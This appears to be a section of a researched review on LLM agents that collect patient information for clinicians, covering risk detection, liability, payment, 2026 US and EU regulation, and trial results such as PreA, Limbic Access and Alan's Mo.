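The developers decided against this because they did not trust the detection, and a single missed case would breach any contract that promised it. "Our product is NOT for actively sending help in emergency situations," one explained. This was honest and probably wise, but the service was phoning people who feared dying alone and asking about their health, so they understandably expected more.

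Some local officials also wanted the agent to ask about medicines or screen for dementia, but the developers could only make such questions more likely, not guarantee them. The agent had no memory of earlier calls, so it kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk, and treated one man's long-standing illness as new. Without a patient's history, a detector is likely to keep raising alarms about problems the clinic already knows about.

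The agent told one person, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family", and may have congratulated another for feeling unwell. These are documented failures in a service that reports to human staff, though neither was a missed emergency. Jo and colleagues could not have found a missed emergency because they had no access to the calls. The only users they interviewed were people who answered regularly, and half of their interviews were with the developers.

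NAVER released a version with long-term memory in September 2022. In a second paper, published in 2024, Jo and colleagues studied it using 1,252 call logs and interviews with nine users. People disclosed more about their health when the agent remembered earlier calls, but some worried about privacy. Newer LLMs would follow a list of questions more reliably than HyperCLOVA did. Teleoperators would still not have the power to send help with either long-term memory or a newer LLM.

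### How well software recognises danger

Much of the research on detecting suicide risk did not use conversations with patients. In *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 studies and found that most of the work on social media used public posts, such as those on Reddit and Twitter. Few studies tested a model in real care. People who post publicly about suicide have already chosen to talk about it, whereas a patient may hint at it to a clinic's agent to see how it reacts.

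Tests with simulated patients come closer. *K-Bench* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations to check whether an LLM notices a risk that the patient expresses, asks about it and responds in proportion. The results support careful use of the leading models for gathering information and recognising concerns that a person should review, which is roughly what an agent that reports to a clinician has to do. Extra reasoning did not, on average, improve how the models handled risk, although it helped the small model in the Kyoto study take a fuller history.

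*K-Bench* does not test whether a model can predict a suicide attempt. It cites research in which clinicians' predictions were better than chance but far too imprecise to use for individual patients. An alert can show that a patient has said something worrying today, but staff should not treat the absence of an alert as a prediction that the patient will be safe.

Simulated patients should also differ in how openly they speak, because a detector that catches "I want to die" may still miss "they'd manage fine without me". *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten simulated users with different levels of risk and of willingness to disclose it. Six clinicians from the company Spring Health rated 90 of their conversations with general-purpose chatbots, and an LLM rated the conversations using the same form.

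*Beyond Simulations* (2026) studies 20,000 conversations between real users and a therapy chatbot called Ash. A second LLM reads transcripts and independently judges whether Ash's detection system should have flagged them. Its instructions include warnings that false alarms do serious harm and that people may hint at suicidal thoughts or deny them. This check is much cheaper than having clinicians read every conversation. But if both systems overlook the same hints, the check will count a missed patient as a correct result.

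An agent also needs to respond well once it notices a risk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) had 43 therapists and trainees assess OLMo-2-32b, an open LLM. The more signs of risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of clinical practice. If an agent that reports to a clinician did this, patients could feel dismissed, and the clinician would get the least information about those in most danger. The study tested only one model, and newer ones may behave differently.

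Physical symptoms are easier to detect if the agent asks about them one at a time. *CareCall* (2020) describes an earlier system of the same name, which phoned people in Korea and Japan twice a day after they had been in contact with a Covid patient. It asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing symptoms. Over three months it had a false positive rate of 0.9% and missed one case. These results are little evidence of how well an agent would detect symptoms in free conversation, where a patient might mention breathlessness while complaining about the stairs. The one missed case is hard to interpret without knowing how many people fell ill.

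### Is there a duty to read?

If Ruth's message about her chest sat unread until Thursday and she died on Wednesday, a court would generally ask whether the clinic had taken reasonable care and whether a lapse had caused her death, though negligence law differs between countries and between American states. A doctor who receives a digest is not automatically obliged to read it the same night. But the clinic chose the agent and approved its questions, so it would struggle to argue that nobody needed to look at the answers. It would be in a stronger position if Ruth had sent smartwatch readings unprompted.

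What the clinic had told her would also matter. The agent could begin every conversation with "Your doctor will read this on Thursday. If you have chest pain, call an ambulance now." The same warning buried in the terms of use would probably matter less, especially if the agent then asked about chest pain and thanked her for the answer.

Who is responsible for a missed alert depends on the step at which the failure happened. These are likely starting points, and more than one party could be liable.

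| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| The detector failed to flag a plain report of chest pain | The software company, and the clinic if it never tested the detector |
| The alert went to an inbox that nobody watches at night | The clinic |
| A nurse closed the alert without reading it | The nurse and the nurse's employer |
| The nurse had 200 alerts that shift | Mainly the clinic, for setting up work that nobody could do |
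| The patient never mentioned the pain | Possibly nobody, unless the protocol should have included the question |

Contracts between clinics and software companies can shift the cost of a claim from one to the other, but they do not normally remove a patient's right to sue. A record of who opened each summary and when would be evidence in any dispute. Some clinics may be tempted not to keep such a record, but they would then find it hard to show that anyone had looked at a summary.

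### Who pays for the reading?

Seoul paid people specifically to monitor CareCall, but most clinicians would have to fit reading digests into their existing work. In the United States, a doctor who bills for a visit by time can count preparation only if it happens on the day of the visit. Ruth's doctor could count the minute spent on her digest on Thursday morning, but not if the doctor had read it on Wednesday evening.

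Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays for "remote therapeutic monitoring" of patients between visits. Patients can report some of the information themselves, but Medicare covers only certain kinds of care and requires live contact with the patient and a minimum amount of staff time. The software must also count as a medical device, so a company that designs its agent to avoid device regulation may make it harder for clinics to get paid for using it.

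Doctors on a salary, or in practices that receive a fixed sum per patient, earn nothing extra for reading the summaries, so their main concern is whether their employer cancels other work to make time for it. Night cover for alerts costs more, because someone has to be available even if no alert arrives.

### The rules in December 2026

#### American device rules

Software that helps clinicians make decisions counts as a medical device in the United States unless it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January, explains them:

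1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a continuous glucose trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis of any recommendation independently.

Ruth's digest would probably meet all four. The FDA lists patient summaries among its examples of software that can fall outside the device rules, and it treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information. The guidance also recommends telling the clinician about missing data, which a "not asked" entry does.

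FDA's examples of medical devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. In an emergency, the clinician has too little time to check the basis of the alert, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, gets worse under time pressure. FDA also counts failing to act because no prompt came as automation bias. For example, a nurse who trusts the alerts may stop reading the conversations that do not trigger one.

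Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device function, although FDA does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Even a message telling Ruth to call an ambulance could be covered. A company can therefore face lighter regulation if its agent only writes summaries than if it also tries to catch emergencies. This is an unfortunate incentive, because an agent that records Ruth's chest pain and does nothing about it until Thursday is riskier for her.

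The guidance is not legally binding and, as the law firm Frier Levitt points out, does not directly address medical chatbots. Companies have to work out for themselves how the criteria apply to an agent.

#### FDA and mental health

The FDA advisory committee that met in November 2025 discussed a device that gives therapy, so its advice applies only indirectly to an agent that reports to a therapist. The committee advises FDA but cannot make rules. Its members wanted studies to count false negatives, meaning the cases a device misses, and wanted the prescriber to be able to see how the patient was using the device. They were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

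The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition by late September 2026, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on the website of a company that sells a mental health app. The tracker counted 1,614 authorisations of other kinds of AI-enabled devices. An agent that only collects information for a therapist might not need authorisation, so it could be legal without being on the list.

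In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments on how to assess risk, test products before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). On those two scales, an agent that summarises a sleep diary would rank well below one that decides whether to wake a nurse. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that hundreds of comments had arrived. A discussion paper does not change the law, so the January guidance remains the main text for agents that report to clinicians.

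#### European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. A program that only stores or forwards a patient's answers usually does not count. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, so software that detects emergencies could face much stricter checks than software that summarises a sleep diary.

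The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment and systems for triaging emergency patients. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for emergency triage and August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Since August 2026, companies have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

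A new EU directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This could help a patient whose clear report of chest pain set off no alert, but it would be less useful to one whose alert worked and was never read.

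#### State laws on AI in therapy

One of the strictest laws is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the legislature's record of *HB1806* (2025). It allows psychologists, counsellors, social workers and other licensed therapists to use AI for records and administration, provided they keep "full responsibility" for everything it produces. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation and consent to its use, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

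The act forbids these therapists to let AI interact with clients in "therapeutic communication". That term includes talking with a client to understand their thoughts, emotions or experiences, as a diary agent does. An Illinois psychologist could therefore have an LLM summarise a client's written worksheets, but probably could not assign the client an agent like TherAIssist. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

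Therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Taken literally, this ban would cover software that looks for suicidal thoughts in a client's messages, even if it only alerted the therapist. A fixed form that asks directly about suicide would be safer legally, because ordinary program code can pass on a "yes" without AI.

The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is less clear how these limits apply to a psychiatrist who uses a tool like MindfulDiary. Ruth's conversation about blood pressure tablets is not therapy and falls outside the act.

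Other states set different limits. Nevada also restricts mental health professionals to administrative uses of AI. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to identify themselves as AI and limits what companies can do with users' data. In California, clinics that use generative AI to send patients clinical information must label the messages as AI-generated and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them first. A company that sells one agent across the country may have to switch off its questions about mood in one state and add a notice in another.

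## What trials found about consultations and workload

At two large hospitals in western China, patients wait more than half an hour to see a specialist for about four minutes. Many have no referral letter, because people in China often go to a hospital without seeing a family doctor first. The specialist therefore has to spend part of the four minutes finding out why the patient has come.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an intake agent called PreA, run at these hospitals between February and April 2025. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviewed selected research on AI intake in October. Of the studies it lists, the PreA trial is the only randomised one in which doctors used an agent's report with real patients.

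### The PreA trial

Patients, or relatives answering for them, used PreA on a phone by voice or text. It was meant to finish in eight to ten exchanges, because the patients and staff who helped design it wanted it to be quick. It then wrote a report with the patient's symptoms, medical history and family history, along with up to three possible diagnoses, tests to consider and treatment recommendations.

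Before the trial, the researchers trained another version of PreA on recordings of 515 consultations in local clinics. In simulated cases, this version copied the doctors' bad habits by skipping standard questions, failing to give a diagnosis 30% of the time, and using an unfriendly tone. The trial used the version without this training. A hospital that trains an agent on its own hurried consultations could have the same problems.

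The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people from the waiting rooms to three groups and analysed results for 2,069. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from a medical assistant, and the third did not use it. The 111 specialists worked in 24 fields, including surgery and paediatrics. They read each report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, so that they could not paste it into their notes.

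| Average result | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Patient's time with PreA | 3.51 minutes | None |
| Doctor's rating of how much the report helped with care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patient's rating of the doctor's attentiveness (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |

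Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Help from an assistant made no significant difference. This is good for hospitals, because an assistant who stayed for the whole conversation would spend about three and a half minutes to save the doctor just over one minute.

### The net saving

The consultation times exclude the time doctors spent reading the reports, which has to come off the saving:

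**Shorter consultation: 4.41 − 3.14 = 1.27 minutes**

**Extra reading: 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18 minutes**

**Net saving for the doctor: 1.27 − 0.18 = 1.09 minutes**

Patients talked to PreA for three and a half minutes, which saved the doctor about 65 seconds per consultation. Counting that conversation, patients spent 6.65 minutes on their history and consultation instead of 4.41. The extra time mattered little to them because they were already sitting in a waiting room, but Ruth, who answers her agent at home in the evening, gives up time she could have used for something else.

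If a specialist saw 28 patients in a shift and all of them used PreA, the specialist would save about half an hour. The doctors in the trial seem to have used the time to see more patients. They averaged 28.5 per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial.

A rough calculation suggests that PreA could just about account for this difference if doctors used nearly all the time it saved for extra appointments. Each specialist had about 19 patients in the trial, of whom about 12 used PreA. If all 12 came in the same shift, PreA would have saved the doctor about 13 minutes, enough for three or four more short consultations. The researchers matched the two sets of doctors on specialty, seniority and other characteristics, but they did not choose at random which doctors took part, and doctors who work quickly may have been more willing to join. The confidence interval for the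 increase is also wide, from 3% to 27%.

Although shifts were faster with PreA, only 54% of the specialists thought it reduced their workload. Patients of participating doctors waited an average of 33.5 minutes, compared with 34.7 for patients of matched doctors, which is not a significant difference.

### What PreA was up against

Doctors whose patients had not used PreA also received a report, but it contained only the patient's age and sex, which probably explains their low rating of 1.73 out of 5. A paper form asking what was wrong, when it started and which medicines the patient took might have saved some of the time that PreA saved. Sorin and Klang suggest comparing AI intake with a brief form that reaches the clinician at the same stage. In the Kyoto simulation, the weakest version of the LLM did not clearly beat multiple-choice questions, so a conversation may not always be better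 than a form.

Some of the time saved may also have come from PreA's suggested diagnoses rather than from the patient's history, so an agent that reports only what the patient said might save less. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions. Of those, 63 named the suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, and 56 named the history-taking.

Patients knew whether they had used PreA. Doctors did not know whether an assistant had helped, but they could easily see whether a report contained more than age and sex. Consultation length is a more objective measure than patients' ratings, but the doctor still decides when a consultation ends and may feel it should be shorter after reading a long report. Patients' ratings are easier to influence, because someone who has just been asked nine or ten questions about their illness may feel better looked after whatever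 the doctor does next.

### Did the doctors copy the reports?

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted PreA's conclusions. Using 876 of the doctors' notes, they trained a text classifier to tell which patients had used PreA. It scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. The notes also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

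This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although copying was difficult anyway because the report appeared only on the patient's phone. It is weaker evidence that doctors thought independently. If a doctor reads "probably gastritis", stops looking for other explanations and writes "gastritis", the note looks the same as one from a doctor who reached that diagnosis independently.

The researchers also compared PreA's reports with doctors' notes for the same patients. The reports and notes agreed on the history in 65.8% of cases, the diagnosis in 66.7% and the tests in 70.7%. These figures probably understate PreA's accuracy, because most of the remaining notes were blank. The report and the note disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, so they agreed at least 92% of the time when the doctor had written something. This could be because PreA was right, because the doctors followed it,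 or both.

Experts rated PreA's histories 4.73 out of 5 and the doctors' 2.93, without knowing which were which. This comparison counted blank notes and left out cases where PreA and the doctor disagreed, so it is weak evidence of who takes better histories. Since some notes were blank, PreA's reports might be useful as draft records, but the next doctor could use them only if they were saved somewhere other than the patient's phone.

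### Are shorter visits better?

Tao and colleagues did not report whether PreA led to more correct diagnoses, fewer return visits or better health. Patients found their doctors more attentive, which suggests that the doctors were not simply rushing them out, although an attentive doctor can still miss something in a three-minute consultation.

In a small trial, patients who learned about their CT scan from a chatbot needed less time with a doctor but felt less reassured. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* describes 86 patients who got their information about the scan from either the chatbot or a doctor. The chatbot group then needed a median of 120 seconds with a doctor, compared with 195 for the other group. Both groups found the information about equally clear, but when asked how well it had relieved their concerns, the chatbot group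 gave an average of 6.46 out of 10 and the doctor group 8.30. The comparison with PreA is loose because this chatbot explains a procedure and does not take a history. Still, a consultation can reassure patients as well as inform them, and a clinic that measures only consultation time won't notice if patients get less reassurance.

A good summary should sometimes make a visit longer, because it may reveal a problem that the patient would not have raised in person. Sorin and Klang argue that researchers should judge a longer visit by what the extra assessment achieved instead of counting it as a failure to save time. They also cite an experiment with 20 family doctors and 224 patients. When doctors asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss, fewer concerns went unaddressed than before, and visits did not get longer.

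It is hard to say how much time PreA would save where consultations are longer. American primary care visits usually last 15 to 20 minutes. If PreA saved the same 65 seconds, that would be 5% to 7% of the visit, but if it cut the visit by the same 28.7%, it would save four to six minutes. The true saving could well lie in between, because a longer visit includes more history-taking but also more examination and explanation, which a report cannot replace. Saving a minute per visit would not let a clinic with fixed 20-minute slots see more patients, but clinicians could use that minute to explain a new medicine properly.

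### When the doctor gets no report

Two other randomised studies tested agents that mainly prepare the patient. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, American adults used an agent in the Google Health app before an appointment. The agent gathered some background, explained what to expect, suggested questions to ask and wrote a summary for the patient to keep, but sent nothing to the clinician. Another group used a more concise version of the agent, and the main analysis combined the two versions. A comparison group used a chatbot with the same LLM and only a minimal prompt.

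After the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. The agent's users were also more confident about what to ask. There is less evidence that feeling prepared changed the consultation itself. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a clinician. Of these, 72% of the agent's users had raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% of the plain chatbot's users. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few people the study could have missed a real effect.

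Users' satisfaction was also a poor guide to quality. Three primary care doctors rated a sample of the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the users' own. Gathering background was among the agent's weaker steps, and the doctors rated it comprehensive in about three-quarters of the conversations. The researchers note that an agent that reports to a clinician would need to ask more.

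The Google Health study, which Alphabet funded, also lost many participants. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but most never started a conversation, and the analysis covers 802. It includes 46% of the conversations with the agent and 37% of those with the plain chatbot. The researchers excluded the rest mainly because they were empty, were unrelated to health or started in another part of the app. Uneven exclusions like these can make randomised groups less comparable. About 42% of the conversations in the analysis ended before the agent or chatbot had covered everything the person had asked for.

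#### Sichuan

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. The hospital sent a link to a medical chatbot to a random half of patients when they booked an appointment online. The experiment covered 11,666 visits to 117 doctors. The chatbot asked about symptoms and gave advice, but the paper does not describe any report to the doctor.

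Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. When they did use it, they averaged barely more than one message each, and two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. The chatbot nearly always recommended tests without reservation, but attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics.

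Doctors' decisions also changed for patients who received a link. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Few patients used the link, so Chen and colleagues estimate that the effect on those who did was about six times larger, a drop of 27 points in prescriptions. That is a large effect for a single message, and the estimate assumes that receiving a link had no effect on people who ignored it.

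Fewer prescriptions may be good in a hospital that prescribes to 87% of its patients, but the experiment cannot show which prescriptions were unnecessary. The effect on the relationship between doctors and patients is more worrying. Patients who were sent a link were less satisfied with their visit, less inclined to follow the doctor's advice and found communication less smooth. Doctors found these patients clearer about their symptoms and easier to talk to, but also less compliant. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and some of these estimates are imprecise.

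| | PreA trial | Google Health study | Sichuan experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the patient used the agent | In the waiting room | At any time before a visit | After booking, on average a day before the visit |
| What the clinician received | A full report, with possible diagnoses and tests | Nothing from the agent | No report described |
| Comparison group | No agent; a report with age and sex only | A chatbot with a minimal prompt | No chatbot |
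| Patients' verdict | More satisfied with the visit | Better prepared and more satisfied with the tool | Less satisfied with the visit |

One explanation for the contrast between the two Chinese studies is that PreA's doctors had read what the patient told the agent and could start from that report. In Sichuan, the patient might arrive with a chatbot's opinion that the doctor had not seen and had no chance to correct. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. PreA asked roughly nine questions in a waiting room with staff nearby, while the Sichuan chatbot mostly answered a single question at home. The doctors' ways of working may have differed too.

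The Sichuan result also points to a risk with agents that collect information: they may create demand for a scan if they suggest one to the patient before the doctor has decided. Talk2Care and RECOVER avoid this because they give no medical advice.

### Pilots with real patients

In the Boston study of AMIE, many doctors did not read the transcript or summary before the visit. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they said they had not had a chance to look at either document. Doctors are therefore known to have read at least some of the material in 44 visits, or 45%. AMIE had no link to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Doctors in a busy clinic can easily miss a document that arrives outside the record system.

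Doctors who had read the material found it helpful in 75% of cases, trusted it in 64%, and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's reports to those of a third-year medical student and described spending less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking and discussing. Brodeur and colleagues interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study, so the interviews may underrepresent those who ignored the reports.

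The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE made visits shorter or better. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients. This figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the treating doctors had received its list, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis.

Sorin and Klang describe two smaller pilots. In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or carers gave their histories to ChatGPT while they waited. Doctors who reviewed the summaries liked them but noticed that they lacked details about earlier visits. No one used the summaries to guide care. At a spine clinic, an agent called Spine-GPT produced more complete histories, as measured by an 18-item checklist. That study was not randomised, and its report gives inconsistent figures for the number of patients.

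### Limbic Access in the NHS

The largest body of data comes from a chatbot that people in England use to refer themselves for therapy. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, 2023) covers 64,862 patients of nine NHS Talking Therapies services between November 2021 and August 2022. A third of them used the chatbot, Limbic Access, made by the company behind Limbic Care. The others phoned, filled in a web form, or came through their GP or another health service.

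Limbic Access first collects the details needed for a referral. It then offers further questions, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and space for patients to describe their problems in their own words. The answers go into the patient's record, where the clinician can read them before the assessment. Referrals to these services do not usually include such questionnaires.

| Result | Limbic Access | Other routes |
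|---|---|---|
| Average length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Reliable recovery | 58.0% | 27.4% |

A saving of nearly 13 minutes per assessment is much larger than PreA's. Across the 21,568 patients who used the chatbot, it would come to about 4,600 hours of clinicians' time. But some of the saving may have come from the booking system, because the services used patients' answers to decide how long an appointment to book, and people with milder symptoms could get a shorter one. Shorter assessments are still a real saving if they are good enough, but they don't prove that clinicians got through the same questions faster.

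The recovery rate among Limbic Access users is too high to be explained by its questionnaire alone. About 3% of users skipped some or all of the clinical questions, so their clinicians knew less about them in advance. Their assessments took 52.8 minutes, almost as long as those of patients who came by other routes. Yet 46.9% of them recovered, compared with 27.4% of patients from other routes. Nearly two-thirds of the gap in recovery between Limbic Access users and other patients therefore seems largely unrelated to what clinicians read beforehand. The 46.9% is a rough figure because only 153 of the patients who skipped questions had finished treatment.

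Self-selection is a more likely explanation, as in the Limbic Care study. Someone who finds a therapy service's website and refers themselves may be more ready for therapy than someone whose GP sent them. Rollwage adjusted for severity but had no information on the age, sex or background of the comparison group. He argues that selection is an unlikely explanation because another study found higher recovery rates across whole services that had adopted the tool. Comparing whole services is better, but services that adopt new software early may also be improving in other ways.

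The 58.7% recovery rate among patients who answered all the questions is hard to attribute only to the information they gave, because people with enough energy to finish a long questionnaire may also do better in therapy. Patients also had to answer the questions before they could book their own assessment, which probably explains why those who answered them all waited 15 days for it, while those who skipped questions waited 20.

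Limbic has a large stake in these results. *Correction* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) added an author whom the journal article had left out and updated the statement of interests, but did not change the results. Seven of the eight authors own shares in Limbic; six of them work for the company and the other is a paid consultant. The eighth author works for Everyturn, which ran the services.

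### Work outside the consultation

Staff may spend more time outside the consultation than the chat agent saves within it. In Boston, a coordinator checked the appointment list every day and phoned patients. A routine service could do without the supervising doctors, but it would still need someone to help patients who could not log in, and the supervisors said this problem was common. Some of the Boston doctors also disliked preparing twice for the same patient, first when AMIE's report arrived and again at their usual time.

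Supervising a chat agent can involve a lot of work. Mo is an agent in a French medical chat service owned by Alan, a health insurer whose members can message a doctor through its app. Unlike most agents in this field, Mo answers patients' questions as well as asking its own. A GP has to rate each of its messages within 15 minutes, review the whole conversation at the end, and then write to the patient.

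Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Medical AI*, tested Mo for three weeks. The service offered it to a random half of the patients in 926 suitable conversations, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. When patients were offered Mo, the typical reply took 12 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes when only doctors answered. Patients rated the conversations in which Mo was offered slightly higher for satisfaction (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and clarity, and about the same for trust and empathy. Only 20% of patients gave a rating, and five of the six authors work for Alan.

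The GPs reviewed 1,265 messages, hid three, and found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation. Doctors had to look at every message to find these problems. The paper does not report whether reviewing Mo's replies took less time than writing their own, and it leaves the effect on doctors' workload to later research. Reviewing may save little time if a doctor has to follow a conversation closely enough to step in within 15 minutes. If an agent only asks questions, the doctor can read the conversation later, unless the patient reports something urgent.

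Other claims about workload have weaker evidence because nobody measured how much time Talk2Care or CareCall saved. A trial could settle this by recording for a few weeks how much time everyone spends on each patient, including receptionists who reset passwords and nurses who answer false alerts.

### Patients who could not or did not take part

PreA shortened consultations in every age group and at every level of education and income, including among people whom digital services often leave out. About 15% of participants had no more than a primary education, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. Relatives could answer on a patient's behalf, and they made up more than a fifth of participants. The trial still required someone who could use a mobile phone, and it excluded people over 80 and those with psychological disorders.

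Take-up was very different in Sichuan, where the hospital only sent a link and no staff were nearby. A minority of patients used the chatbot, and they were more likely to be young, male and employed. Chen and colleagues also found that doctors did not change how they treated patients who had no access to the chatbot, so any benefit or harm went only to those who used it.

The American and French studies started with narrower groups. Alan's eligible patients had an average age of 32, and Mo turned away 41% of conversations, including those with signs of mental distress. The Google Health app study accepted only English speakers with an Android phone. The Boston study required a computer, and about 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Sorin and Klang report that during development of P&P Care, another Chinese health chatbot, users had trouble starting a conversation,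 correcting mistakes and controlling its length. They recommend that trials report how many people finish, and how many concerns the agent misses, separately by age, language and health literacy.

A clinic could give the time an agent saves to patients who cannot use it. With PreA's figures, four patients who use the agent together save the doctor about four minutes, which would nearly double the length of a consultation for a fifth patient who has no phone. The specialists in western China seem to have used the time to see more patients instead.
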